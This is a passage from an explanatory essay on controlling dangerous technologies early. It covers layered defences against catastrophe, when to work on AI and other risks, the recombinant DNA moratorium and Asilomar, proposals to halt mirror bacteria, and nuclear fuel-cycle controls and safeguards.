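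A single imperfect control may be enough for carbon, but not for a danger that one failure could release. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of protection against the worst disasters. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response keeps one that has started from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everybody, for example because some people live in isolated places or have stored food. More generally, resilience is a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Response and resilience are both downstream, but people can prepare them long before any harm occurs, so they may also be early.

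If c is the chance that a danger gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience, the chance of extinction is

p = c × g × e

Halving any one of the three chances also halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which chance people can halve most often with the money they have. The answer depends on how the disaster grows. A large asteroid does worldwide damage at once, so g is close to 100% and hard to reduce, and the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. An epidemic starts small and spreads in many steps, which gives people more opportunities to respond, and an early response does far more than a late one. A nuclear war can start with a few people at the top of a chain of command. There are few points at which to intervene, but succeeding at one of them would achieve a great deal.

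### A worked example with invented numbers

The same multiplication works for smaller disasters. Suppose laboratories in one country study a fungus that attacks wheat, and a nationwide crop failure would cost $100 billion. All the figures are invented, and the probabilities cover one decade.

| Stage | Chance | Control that would halve it | Cost of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fungus escapes from a laboratory | 20% | A ban on half of the experiments | $1.5 billion |
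| It then spreads across the country | 50% | More field inspectors | $0.5 billion |
| It then ruins the harvest | 40% | A store of resistant seed | $0.3 billion |

The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $100 billion, or $4 billion. Any one of the controls would cut it to $2 billion, so each is worth its price on its own, but buying all three is not worthwhile. The seed store is the cheapest, so it should come first, and it saves $2 billion. The inspectors then halve the remaining loss, saving another $1 billion. After that, the ban would save only $0.5 billion, a third of its cost. The ban would be the best buy if nobody could breed resistant wheat and field inspection did not work.

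This calculation slightly understates the value of prevention, because it counts only the final disaster. If any escape also ruined $5 billion of crops near the laboratory, the expected loss would rise by $1 billion, and only the ban would reduce that additional loss.

The ban saves less if it doesn't cover every laboratory. If it binds only the laboratories responsible for 60% of the risk of escape and halves their share, the chance of escape falls from 20% to 14%, and the ban alone saves $1.2 billion instead of $2 billion. If half of the forbidden experiments then move to laboratories outside the ban, the chance is 17% and the saving is $0.6 billion. If those laboratories are also twice as likely to let the fungus out, the chance returns to 20% and the ban achieves nothing. The seed store doesn't have this weakness, because resistant wheat survives the fungus wherever it came from.

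The most serious error comes from treating the layers as independent. Suppose that one ministry pays for laboratory safety, field inspection and the care of existing seed stocks, and that there is a one in five chance that it loses its budget. With the budget, the three chances are 10%, 40% and 30%. Without it they are 60%, 90% and 80%. The averages are still 20%, 50% and 40%, but the chance of a ruined harvest is now

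0.8 × (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.3) + 0.2 × (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8) = 9.6%

and the expected loss is $9.6 billion. Someone who multiplied the averages would have missed more than half of the risk. Nine-tenths of it comes from the case in which the ministry has no money, so protecting the ministry's budget would do more good than any of the three controls.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave interactions between layers out of their calculation, but they warn about conditions that weaken several layers at once, such as regional wars that make it harder for countries to cooperate. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation, a runway collision between two planes. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes to the airport where the collision happened, and the crowding had forced controllers to give up the usual separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

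They generally advise spending a substantial amount on each of the three layers, because the cheapest improvements in any one layer soon run out. This holds only for a large budget. Someone with little money should put it all into the cheapest available way to halve the risk.

### How much time is left

The choice also depends on how long people have to prepare. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when work against threats to humanity's survival does the most good. One reason to wait is what he called nearsightedness. People can't see distant dangers clearly, so someone who spends a decade on one may find that it was the wrong danger, or that others would have solved the problem anyway. He thought research on a specific danger might well be worth less than a tenth as much now as later.

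Other kinds of work are more valuable if people do them early. A change of direction saves more effort the sooner it comes, training is useful for longer, and early recruits can bring in others. Ord guessed that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to start early because each step depends on the one before, though he was least sure how much this mattered. He concluded that people should begin with general preparation and leave most work on specific dangers until later. For AI, he based this advice on an estimate from a survey of experts that most of the risk was some 25 to 35 years away.

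Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, objected that nobody knows the date. If the danger comes early, few people will have had time to work on it, so each of them counts for more. He compared human-level AI arriving within twenty years with its arrival in the fifty years after that. He assumed that each doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of success, which makes an extra hour worth less as the total grows. The value of work aimed at early arrival, divided by the value of work aimed at late arrival, is then the product of three ratios:

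- how likely early arrival is compared with late arrival (0.22);
- how relevant today's work would be in the early case compared with the late one (1.5);
- how much work the late problem will receive in total compared with the early one (10).

The figures are median guesses by his colleagues. They thought early arrival less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but the product of the figures is 3.3, which makes work on early arrival about three times as valuable. In a second model, work done now attracts more work later. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received, for which the median guess was a ratio of 3. This gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favours the late problem. The guesses varied widely (those behind the 10 ran from 1.4 to 30), and Cotton-Barratt concluded only that early arrival might be getting too little attention. Center on Long-Term Risk's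 *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* later modelled when to spend money on making human-level AI safe, and it also favours spending more now.

These results depend heavily on the expected date. With the other guesses unchanged, even the second model favours the early problem once early arrival is more than a third as likely as late arrival. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives 2038 as his median date for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. On a smooth curve fitted to those figures, arrival before 2035, the end of Cotton-Barratt's early period, is roughly as likely as arrival in the fifty years after it. Both models would then favour preparing for early arrival, unless the other ratios have also changed a great deal. Ord still warns specialists against planning only for an early date. A book takes about five years to have an effect,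 and he sees a one in five chance that AI will transform the world before then, so writing the book keeps 80% of its value.

These authors write about the efforts of people who want to reduce a risk, not about legal controls, but much of their reasoning applies to both. In the wheat example, breeders might need eight years to produce resistant seed, which would be useless against an escape in the third year, while a ban on experiments could start at once. The likely cause of a disaster may also depend on when it happens. According to *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, if climate change has large effects within a decade, the cause will probably be an unforeseen feedback rather than gradual warming from industry.

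Some upstream controls weaken over time. Ord thinks that by 2035 American limits on chip exports may have backfired, because China will have had 13 years and a strong motive to build its own chip industry. Such controls are therefore most useful to people who expect the danger soon.

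## Can a danger be judged before the technology is used? Recombinant DNA

Early control needs a warning that comes before the harm and is specific enough to act on. In the 1970s molecular biologists gave such a warning about their own research. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that these experiments might spread disease, although none was known to have harmed anyone.

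### Berg's experiment and the 1974 letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 to DNA from bacteria. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. One part of the plan would have put the joined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, described the plan on a summer course, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work in the autumn. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) is partly an insider's account, because Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it issued the rules that followed.

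Biologists already had some evidence about SV40 because early polio vaccines had accidentally carried it into several million people. About 100 scientists reviewed the data in January 1973 and saw no change in the rate or type of cancer. This was reassuring about the virus, but it did not show what the virus's genes might do inside a gut bacterium.

One laboratory's restraint was soon not enough. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference about a much easier way to join DNA from different sources. Other scientists began to ask for the materials, and some wanted to do the kind of experiment Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalls in Time's *Doomsday*. Scientists at the conference had asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and it asked Berg to lead a committee.

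In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The group asked scientists to think hard before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask them to stop. It also asked NIH to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. The group acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt might prevent some worthwhile experiments.

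In the test p × e × H > B, the committee knew neither how likely an accident was (p) nor how bad it would be (H). But it could name the experiments that worried it, so most of molecular biology could continue during a pause of about seven months, which kept B small. A warning can therefore be specific enough to act on even when nobody can quantify the danger.

The committee could be so specific partly because the experiments were about to happen. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study written for an AI safety institute, Grace (2015) found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technique many years ahead. David Baltimore, one of the signatories, told her that the scientists spent little time on dangers more than five years away. The case is good evidence that specialists can identify a risky experiment shortly before they do it, but little evidence of whether they can do so decades in advance.

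*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) reports that academic and industrial laboratories all observed the moratorium, and Grace agrees. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so a secret breach might have gone unnoticed. But academic scientists had little to gain from an experiment they could not publish, and they would have had to hide it from their students.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

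The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, nearly all molecular biologists, along with 16 journalists and a few lawyers. Three working groups had drafted advice on different kinds of experiment, but hardly anyone liked their proposals. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, asked the members of one group to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little experience.

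Two things helped the meeting agree. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, led a session on biological containment, which means working with organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. If that worked, scientists could resume many experiments without building expensive high-security rooms. On the last evening, lawyers described what would happen to a scientist whose experiment hurt somebody. One of them, Alexander Capron, told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers had also warned that less well-informed outsiders might step in if the scientists did not take the lead. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next day only four or five people voted against it. One was James Watson, who had co-discovered DNA's structure and signed the 1974 letter.

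The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most work resume, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. It said that protection should be strictest at the start and that scientists should revise it as they learned more. It also recommended postponing a few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or with genes for toxins.

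An NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended. NIH then spent sixteen months writing detailed guidelines, which it described as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, 1976). The guidelines temporarily banned some experiments and set two requirements for each of the others.

The first requirement was physical containment, which had four levels. P1 meant ordinary good practice, such as wearing a laboratory coat and not eating at the bench. P2 added restricted entry and safety cabinets for work likely to throw droplets into the air. A P3 laboratory kept its air pressure below that of the corridor, so that air flowed in when somebody opened the door. P4 laboratories, of which very few existed, had airlocks, showers for everyone who left, and equipment to sterilise waste and exhaust air.

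The second was biological containment, in three levels called EK1 to EK3. All used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had been kept in laboratories since the 1920s. EK1 was ordinary K-12. EK2 was a version so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million should preserve the joined DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 was a version that animal tests had confirmed was this weak.

Scientists could trade one kind of barrier for the other. Work with random pieces of primate DNA, for instance, required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. NIH ranked this work as especially risky because primate DNA seemed the most likely to contain a virus that could infect people. This was a reasonable guess, and most of the ranking rested on similar guesses.

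NIH could set these rules without a new law because it paid for much of the research. The guidelines bound its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and NIH sent copies to about 25,000 recipients of its funding. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), other federal agencies later agreed to require the same of the researchers they funded. Biologists who broke the rules risked losing the money for all their work. A funder that already reads every proposal also does not need a new inspection agency to find out what laboratories plan to do.

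Even so, scientists did not always follow the rules. In 1977 Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* that researchers in San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, had used a carrier for the DNA that NIH had not yet certified. Scientists found it easier to respect a short moratorium than to follow detailed rules for years in a competitive field.

### How evidence loosened the rules

The 1974 committee had asked for experiments on the hazards. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease reviewed what was known about K-12. They concluded that scientists were very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic strain by accident, because a bacterium needs many traits working together to spread from gut to gut and cause disease.

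NIH also commissioned a direct test, led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin. They exposed mice to weakened K-12 bacteria carrying the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in some of them. The test was demanding because an infection would have been easy to detect. The results, published in 1979, were largely reassuring. The bacteria did not infect the mice. Some forms of the joined DNA caused infections when injected, but much less readily than the virus itself.

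This is stronger evidence than a clean safety record, because the researchers had created conditions in which a large danger should have appeared. But critics pointed out that one mouse virus could not represent every gene, and that infection by any form of the joined DNA showed the feared route was possible. The rules also delayed the test, which was meant to help show whether such work needed a P4 laboratory. The scientists had to wait for a P4 laboratory to run it because it used DNA from a tumour virus.

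NIH first relaxed its guidelines substantially in January 1979, when it exempted some experiments and lowered the requirements for many others. A year later it allowed most work with K-12 at the lowest level of containment. By about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to committees at universities and other institutions. Grace found that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

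Many early restrictions outlast the fears behind them, as European rules on modified crops arguably have. The recombinant DNA rules did not, because the scientists had provided for revision in the Asilomar statement, NIH could change a funding condition without going back to Congress, and the people bound by the rules wanted them relaxed and knew how to argue for it. The last reason is grounds for caution about copying the arrangement, since the same people would have pressed for relaxation even if the evidence had been less clear.

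### What the process left out

The guidelines did not bind private firms that took no federal money. Grace found that firms followed them anyway, and more strictly than most universities. The firms had more money to spend on safety and strong incentives to avoid an accident. This result is useful, but it comes from a time when the industry was small and depended on university scientists.

Commercial interests were already present at Asilomar. Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on the joining technique, and the patent eventually earned the universities and the inventors about $255 million. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), a summary of a critical essay in *Nature*, recounts that one organiser knew about the application but kept quiet because he feared that news of it would make the meeting look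 like a way to end the moratorium for profit.

The scientists also did not consult the people who lived near their laboratories. The group Science for the People sent the meeting's participants an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely by themselves, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. On the day NIH released its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on plans for recombinant DNA research at Harvard. The city paused the riskier experiments and set up a review board of mostly non-scientists.

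Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how the board met twice a week through the autumn of 1976 and listened to scientists on both sides. It then accepted the research, on condition that the city had its own biohazards committee and inspected the laboratories. The council made these terms law in February 1977. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, which the article credits to the trust that the process built. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would surely have attracted firms anyway, but the dispute is still good evidence against the fear that lay people will ban what they do not understand if they are given a say.

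The organisers deliberately left weapons off the agenda. They argued that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered them, and they feared that the subject would cause alarm. Baltimore later said they had "somewhat naively" trusted the treaty, as Jacobsen (2026) reports in *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*.

By then the Soviet Union had already decided to break it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist, told the leadership that genetic engineering would matter for weapons, partly because Soviet biology was behind and the military was the surest source of money. The resulting programme grew to some 40 to 50 facilities, according to testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the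 Soviet Union* (2014), and ran until 1992. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and the South Seattle Emerald article reports that three of them hid their ties to weapons work. As the meeting ended, one Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

The Asilomar scientists did not cause this programme and could hardly have stopped it. American limits did not drive the work to the Soviet Union either, since the Soviet decision came first. The programme shows how much self-regulation depends on who funds the research. American biologists held back partly because the state that funded them wanted caution, whereas Soviet biologists got money by promising the state a weapon. Laboratory codes cannot restrain a government that wants the dangerous result, and the treaty meant to restrain governments had no inspectors.

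### Success, excess caution, luck or self-interest

People still disagree about what the episode proves. Vermeer says Asilomar and the moratorium are widely seen as examples of successful governance. That is fair if success means compliance and rules that could change. Scientists agreed to a burdensome pause, nearly all of them obeyed it, and NIH corrected its rules when evidence came in. But Grace concludes that the feared dangers were close to non-existent, so there was probably very little harm to prevent. The main safety benefit may have been a side effect. Many molecular biologists had come from other fields and handled microbes carelessly, and the new rules made them learn better habits.

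Some scientists, including Anderson, thought the caution excessive from the start, and Watson had come to agree by the time of the Asilomar meeting. Even in 1975, some evidence supported them. Anderson and a British colleague presented data showing that K-12 seldom passed its genes to other gut bacteria, and one working group had made similar calculations, but the meeting moved too fast for participants to absorb them. Including more experts on infectious disease might have saved much trouble. Still, the data did not cover tumour viruses, and a seven-month pause was a small sacrifice for time to think. The guidelines are harder to defend because they stayed largely unchanged for about eighteen months after the Falmouth meeting, while many biologists had to wait for scarce laboratories or give up experiments.

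Fredrickson argues that we should judge Asilomar without considering the lack of disasters since then or the great benefits of the research, because nobody knew about either in 1975. That is the right way to judge the scientists' decision, but it doesn't tell us whether their method would work against a real danger.

On that question, there is a strong case that the scientists were lucky. They resumed most of the work in 1975, two years before Falmouth and four before the polyoma results. In the meantime they relied on containment, and Grace reports that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers had believed. She adds that precautions which halved the chance of an outbreak would halve the harm from a mild organism but only briefly delay a catastrophe. Asilomar's rules might have worked well against a moderate danger, but the record contains no evidence that they would have been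 enough for an extreme one.

The remaining view is that the scientists were protecting their freedom to do research. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, calls the meeting "inherently political". She says the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because the meeting was meant to support a decision already taken, that NIH would develop voluntary controls. Grace collects other signs of self-interest. Several leading participants noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote, and they declined to publish one working group's dissent at length. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky suspected the organisers feared that open disagreement would invite outside control.

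This account explains the agenda very well, but the rules less well. Scientists who only wanted to get back to work had no need to start a moratorium, and NIH's final rules were tighter than those the scientists had proposed. Self-interest probably also made the scientists act faster, since they hoped that writing their own rules would keep Congress from intervening. But that motive favours rules that look responsible, and the public can't easily tell these from rules that work. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is its approach to self-regulation rather than any particular rule. If so, later scientists may have copied self-regulation, the part of Asilomar that the evidence supports least.

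### The 2025 anniversary and mirror organisms

In February 2025 scientists, historians and others met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organisers invited a broader group than in 1975 and included some of the subjects left out then. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists biological weapons, pathogen research, artificial intelligence and the use of engineered organisms outside containment. Participants drafted separate appeals on particular topics rather than agreeing on one set of rules.

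One of those topics was mirror organisms. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a whole cell built from such molecules, and nobody has made one.

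In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards making mirror cells, wrote in *Science* that nobody should try to make one. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and so do the viruses and predators that limit bacterial numbers. A mirror bacterium, built from mirror-image molecules, might escape many of these defences, infect people, animals and plants, and spread with little to stop it. The group thought such a cell was at least ten years away. They asked funders not to support work aimed at making one unless new evidence showed that it would be safe, but they wanted research on mirror molecules to continue.

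Like Berg's committee, these scientists asked others not to make one particular thing and left most related research alone. They also gave their warning much earlier, before any laboratory or company depended on the work, so researchers give up little by following it now. But evidence will be harder to get. Rowe and Martin could test the feared danger of recombinant DNA in mice, under containment, and repeat the test if they doubted the result. The most direct test of a mirror bacterium would require making one. Scientists can study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, but a reassuring result would still leave doubts about a living mirror cell.

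Scientists also disagree about where to stop. A mirror ribosome, which would build mirror proteins, could make drugs cheaply but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Some chemists argue that the cell is too remote a prospect to justify limits on useful tools. Researchers discussed the question at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and that year a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. Neither the scientists' call nor the committee's advice is legally binding. Both depend on funders and laboratories choosing to follow them, and on no government secretly deciding, as the Soviet leadership did, to pursue what scientists have agreed not to make.

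## Does control of a scarce input hold? The nuclear fuel cycle

Scientists' agreements did not bind a Soviet leadership that wanted biological weapons. But controlling nuclear material can restrain even an unwilling government, because a bomb needs this material and it is very hard to make. Governments have tried to control it since 1946, and people who want to control AI through its chips often take those efforts as a model.

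### Why fissile material is a choke point

A nuclear bomb needs material that can sustain a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits causes others to split. In practice this fissile material is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Uranium ore is common, and many countries mine it, but only about seven in every thousand uranium atoms are uranium-235, the kind a uranium bomb needs. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238. The two are almost identical chemically, so separating them is slow and difficult.

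Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. Most of the work of reaching 90% comes at the start. Suppose a plant begins with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 of which are uranium-235, and removes only uranium-238. It must remove about 825 atoms to reach 4%, and then only about 167 more to reach 90%.

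| Share of uranium-235 | Atoms left | Atoms removed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 1,000 | 0 |
| 5% (reactor fuel) | 140 | 860 |
| 20% | 35 | 965 |
| 60% | about 12 | 988 |
| 90% (typical of weapons) | about 8 | 992 |

A plant that makes reactor fuel has done most of the separation that a weapon requires, and the same machines can do the rest.

Reactors turn some of the uranium-238 in their fuel into plutonium. This plutonium is mixed into the spent fuel, which is so radioactive that anyone who handled it without heavy shielding would die. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium from the rest of the fuel. Some countries do this to make new fuel, but separated plutonium is also much easier to steal or use in a bomb.

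A country that wants to build a bomb must enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, unless it buys or steals finished material. These two steps are the choke point, since there are many mines and reactors but few enrichment and reprocessing plants.

### International ownership and its rejection

The first and boldest plan for the choke point was a 1946 proposal for international control. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, wrote it with a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspection alone could work. If countries ran their own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to guess what each government meant to do with the product.

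The panel proposed instead that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Countries could still use small reactors and other facilities that the panel judged safe. Any government caught building its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it gave. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have time to respond.

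Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments that no great power could veto, and he let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. That December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never put into effect.

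Baruch's changes, which some historians blame for the plan's failure, can't have helped, but Stalin seems unlikely to have let foreigners own Soviet uranium on any terms. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949. This was about as early as anyone could have attempted control, when only one country had the weapon and no nuclear power industry existed to object. The attempt failed because the United States wanted to give up its bombs only as the last step, and the Soviet Union would not accept a permanent disadvantage.

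The United States meanwhile tried secrecy. A 1946 law stopped it from sharing nuclear information even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. Britain continued alone and tested its own bomb in 1952.

### Atoms for Peace and India's test

In December 1953 President Eisenhower changed course. Under his Atoms for Peace policy, the United States offered other countries nuclear technology if they promised to use it peacefully and accepted checks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to promote civil nuclear power and inspect it. The United States and the Soviet Union helped dozens of countries build research reactors and trained their scientists.

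This gave the suppliers some influence over programmes that might have gone ahead without them. It also spread skills that could not be taken back. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. It then built its own reprocessing plant, separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and in 1974 exploded a nuclear device, which the Indian government called a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

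India got its plutonium through the usual choke point, not by a new route. It could use the plutonium for a bomb because the supply terms relied on a vague promise and gave the suppliers no right to inspect the reactor.

### What inspectors count

Safeguards are the accounting and inspection by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The accounting resembles a shop's stock check:

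material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A result well above zero means that somebody has made a mistake or taken material. The agency judges the amount against a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough that a country might be able to make one bomb with it. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect a missing significant quantity within about a month if the material is ready to be made into a weapon, three months if it is plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year if it is natural or only slightly enriched uranium.

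These goals are realistic at a power reactor, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. They are much harder to meet at a large reprocessing plant, where the plutonium is dissolved in liquid and every measurement has some error. A plant that handles 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1% of it plutonium, separates some 8,000 kg of plutonium. A 1% standard error in the annual balance would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors would then have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, only if the loss were at least about 3.3 standard errors, or 260 kg. They partly compensate by checking more often and installing cameras and seals, but accounting is still least precise at the plants where it matters most.

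The larger weakness was that inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, which had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, had been running a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites.

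### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the suppliers' club

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, made inspections mandatory for most countries. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five countries that had tested a bomb by the end of 1966 promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly all countries have joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

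The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing. A member can build plants for both openly, under inspection, and then withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The main exporters responded to India's test by closing some of this gap themselves. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under its guidelines, published in 1978, members should require safeguards on what they sell and be especially careful about selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Under American pressure, France cancelled planned sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea in 1976 and to Pakistan in 1978.

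Cold War rivals could cooperate on this because neither side wanted more nuclear powers. But the guidelines are voluntary, and in 2008 the members exempted India, a valued partner whose nuclear test had led to the group's founding, from the rule that buyers must place all their nuclear material under safeguards.

### Does foreign help spread the bomb?

If control of the input works, countries that get help with it should be more likely to build a bomb than countries that don't. Kroenig (2009) tested this in *Importing the Bomb*, using data on nuclear transfers in the second half of the twentieth century. He studied "sensitive" assistance, which the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* defines as state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade material or fuel-cycle facilities. Countries that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, as were countries with more capacity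 of their own. Kroenig concluded that the evidence strongly supports a supply-side approach.

His clearest example is France, which helped Israel from 1959 to 1965. Israel had probably built its first weapon by 1967. The Soviet Union helped China before falling out with Mao, and China later helped Pakistan.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they also faced a military threat. He found this even for help that sounds harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a power reactor. If he is right, Atoms for Peace made proliferation worse, and controls would have to cover much more than enrichment and reprocessing, because the scarce input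 is partly knowledge.

Both studies are observational, and in both the causation may run the other way. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek foreign help and to describe its purpose as peaceful. Researchers can adjust for a country's wealth, industry, enemies and allies, but they can't observe how badly its leaders want the weapon. Also, only seven countries built their first bomb between 1951 and 2000, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received the kind of help that Kroenig studied. With so few cases, a different judgement about one or two countries could noticeably change the result. Some recipients never built a bomb, including Japan, which France helped with reprocessing, and Brazil, which West Germany helped with enrichment.

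Nicholas Miller disputed the link between civilian nuclear power and weapons in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He accepted that a power programme gives a country useful skills, but argued that it also attracts attention and makes sanctions more painful, because the country comes to depend on foreign fuel and parts. The studies support limits on enrichment and reprocessing better than limits on reactors. Receiving an enrichment or reprocessing plant helps a country directly with the hardest step in building a weapon, producing the fissile material, while the effect of a civilian reactor depends on the country's other aims and fears.

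### The centrifuge

R. Scott Kemp argued against the whole supply-side approach in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). Early enrichment plants were enormous and used as much electricity as a city, so only rich countries could build them and they were hard to hide. The gas centrifuge changed this. It separates the two kinds of uranium by spinning them as a gas, and a centrifuge plant can be small and use little power.

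Kemp traced the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries. He concluded that many states, including developing ones, could build a basic centrifuge good enough for a weapons programme, and that small teams had often succeeded without foreign help. Export controls might keep the best materials and machines from a country, but it could use worse ones. Kemp reasoned that if so many countries could build the bomb and so few have, the main reason must be that most do not want it.

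Kemp makes a strong case that export controls cannot prevent proliferation for ever, but a weaker case that they do not delay it. Iraq spent heavily on enrichment in the 1980s and had no bomb when war interrupted the work in 1991. Iran obtained its first centrifuge designs around 1987 and did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006. Poor management explains some of the delay in such programmes, and difficulty in buying parts probably explains some too. Kroenig's finding is also compatible with Kemp's, because foreign help can speed up a bomb programme and make it more likely to succeed even if a determined country could manage without it.

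### Kennedy's forecast and the demand for bombs

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Safeguards and export controls may not fully explain the difference.

But Kennedy's forecast was a warning, conditional on a failure to act. Such estimates mostly reflected how many countries could build a bomb, not how many would choose to. The score that Helm and Sprinz use for treaties shows how much this difference matters. With the five nuclear powers of 1968 as the best possible result, the actual outcome of nine scores (25 − 9) ÷ (25 − 5), or 0.8, if 25 countries would otherwise have had the bomb. If alliances and lack of interest would have held the number at 12 without any control of inputs,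 the score is only 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. If they would have held it at nine, the score is zero.

Some countries clearly refrain from building nuclear weapons for reasons other than a lack of technology. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all have enrichment plants, and Japan also holds tonnes of separated plutonium.

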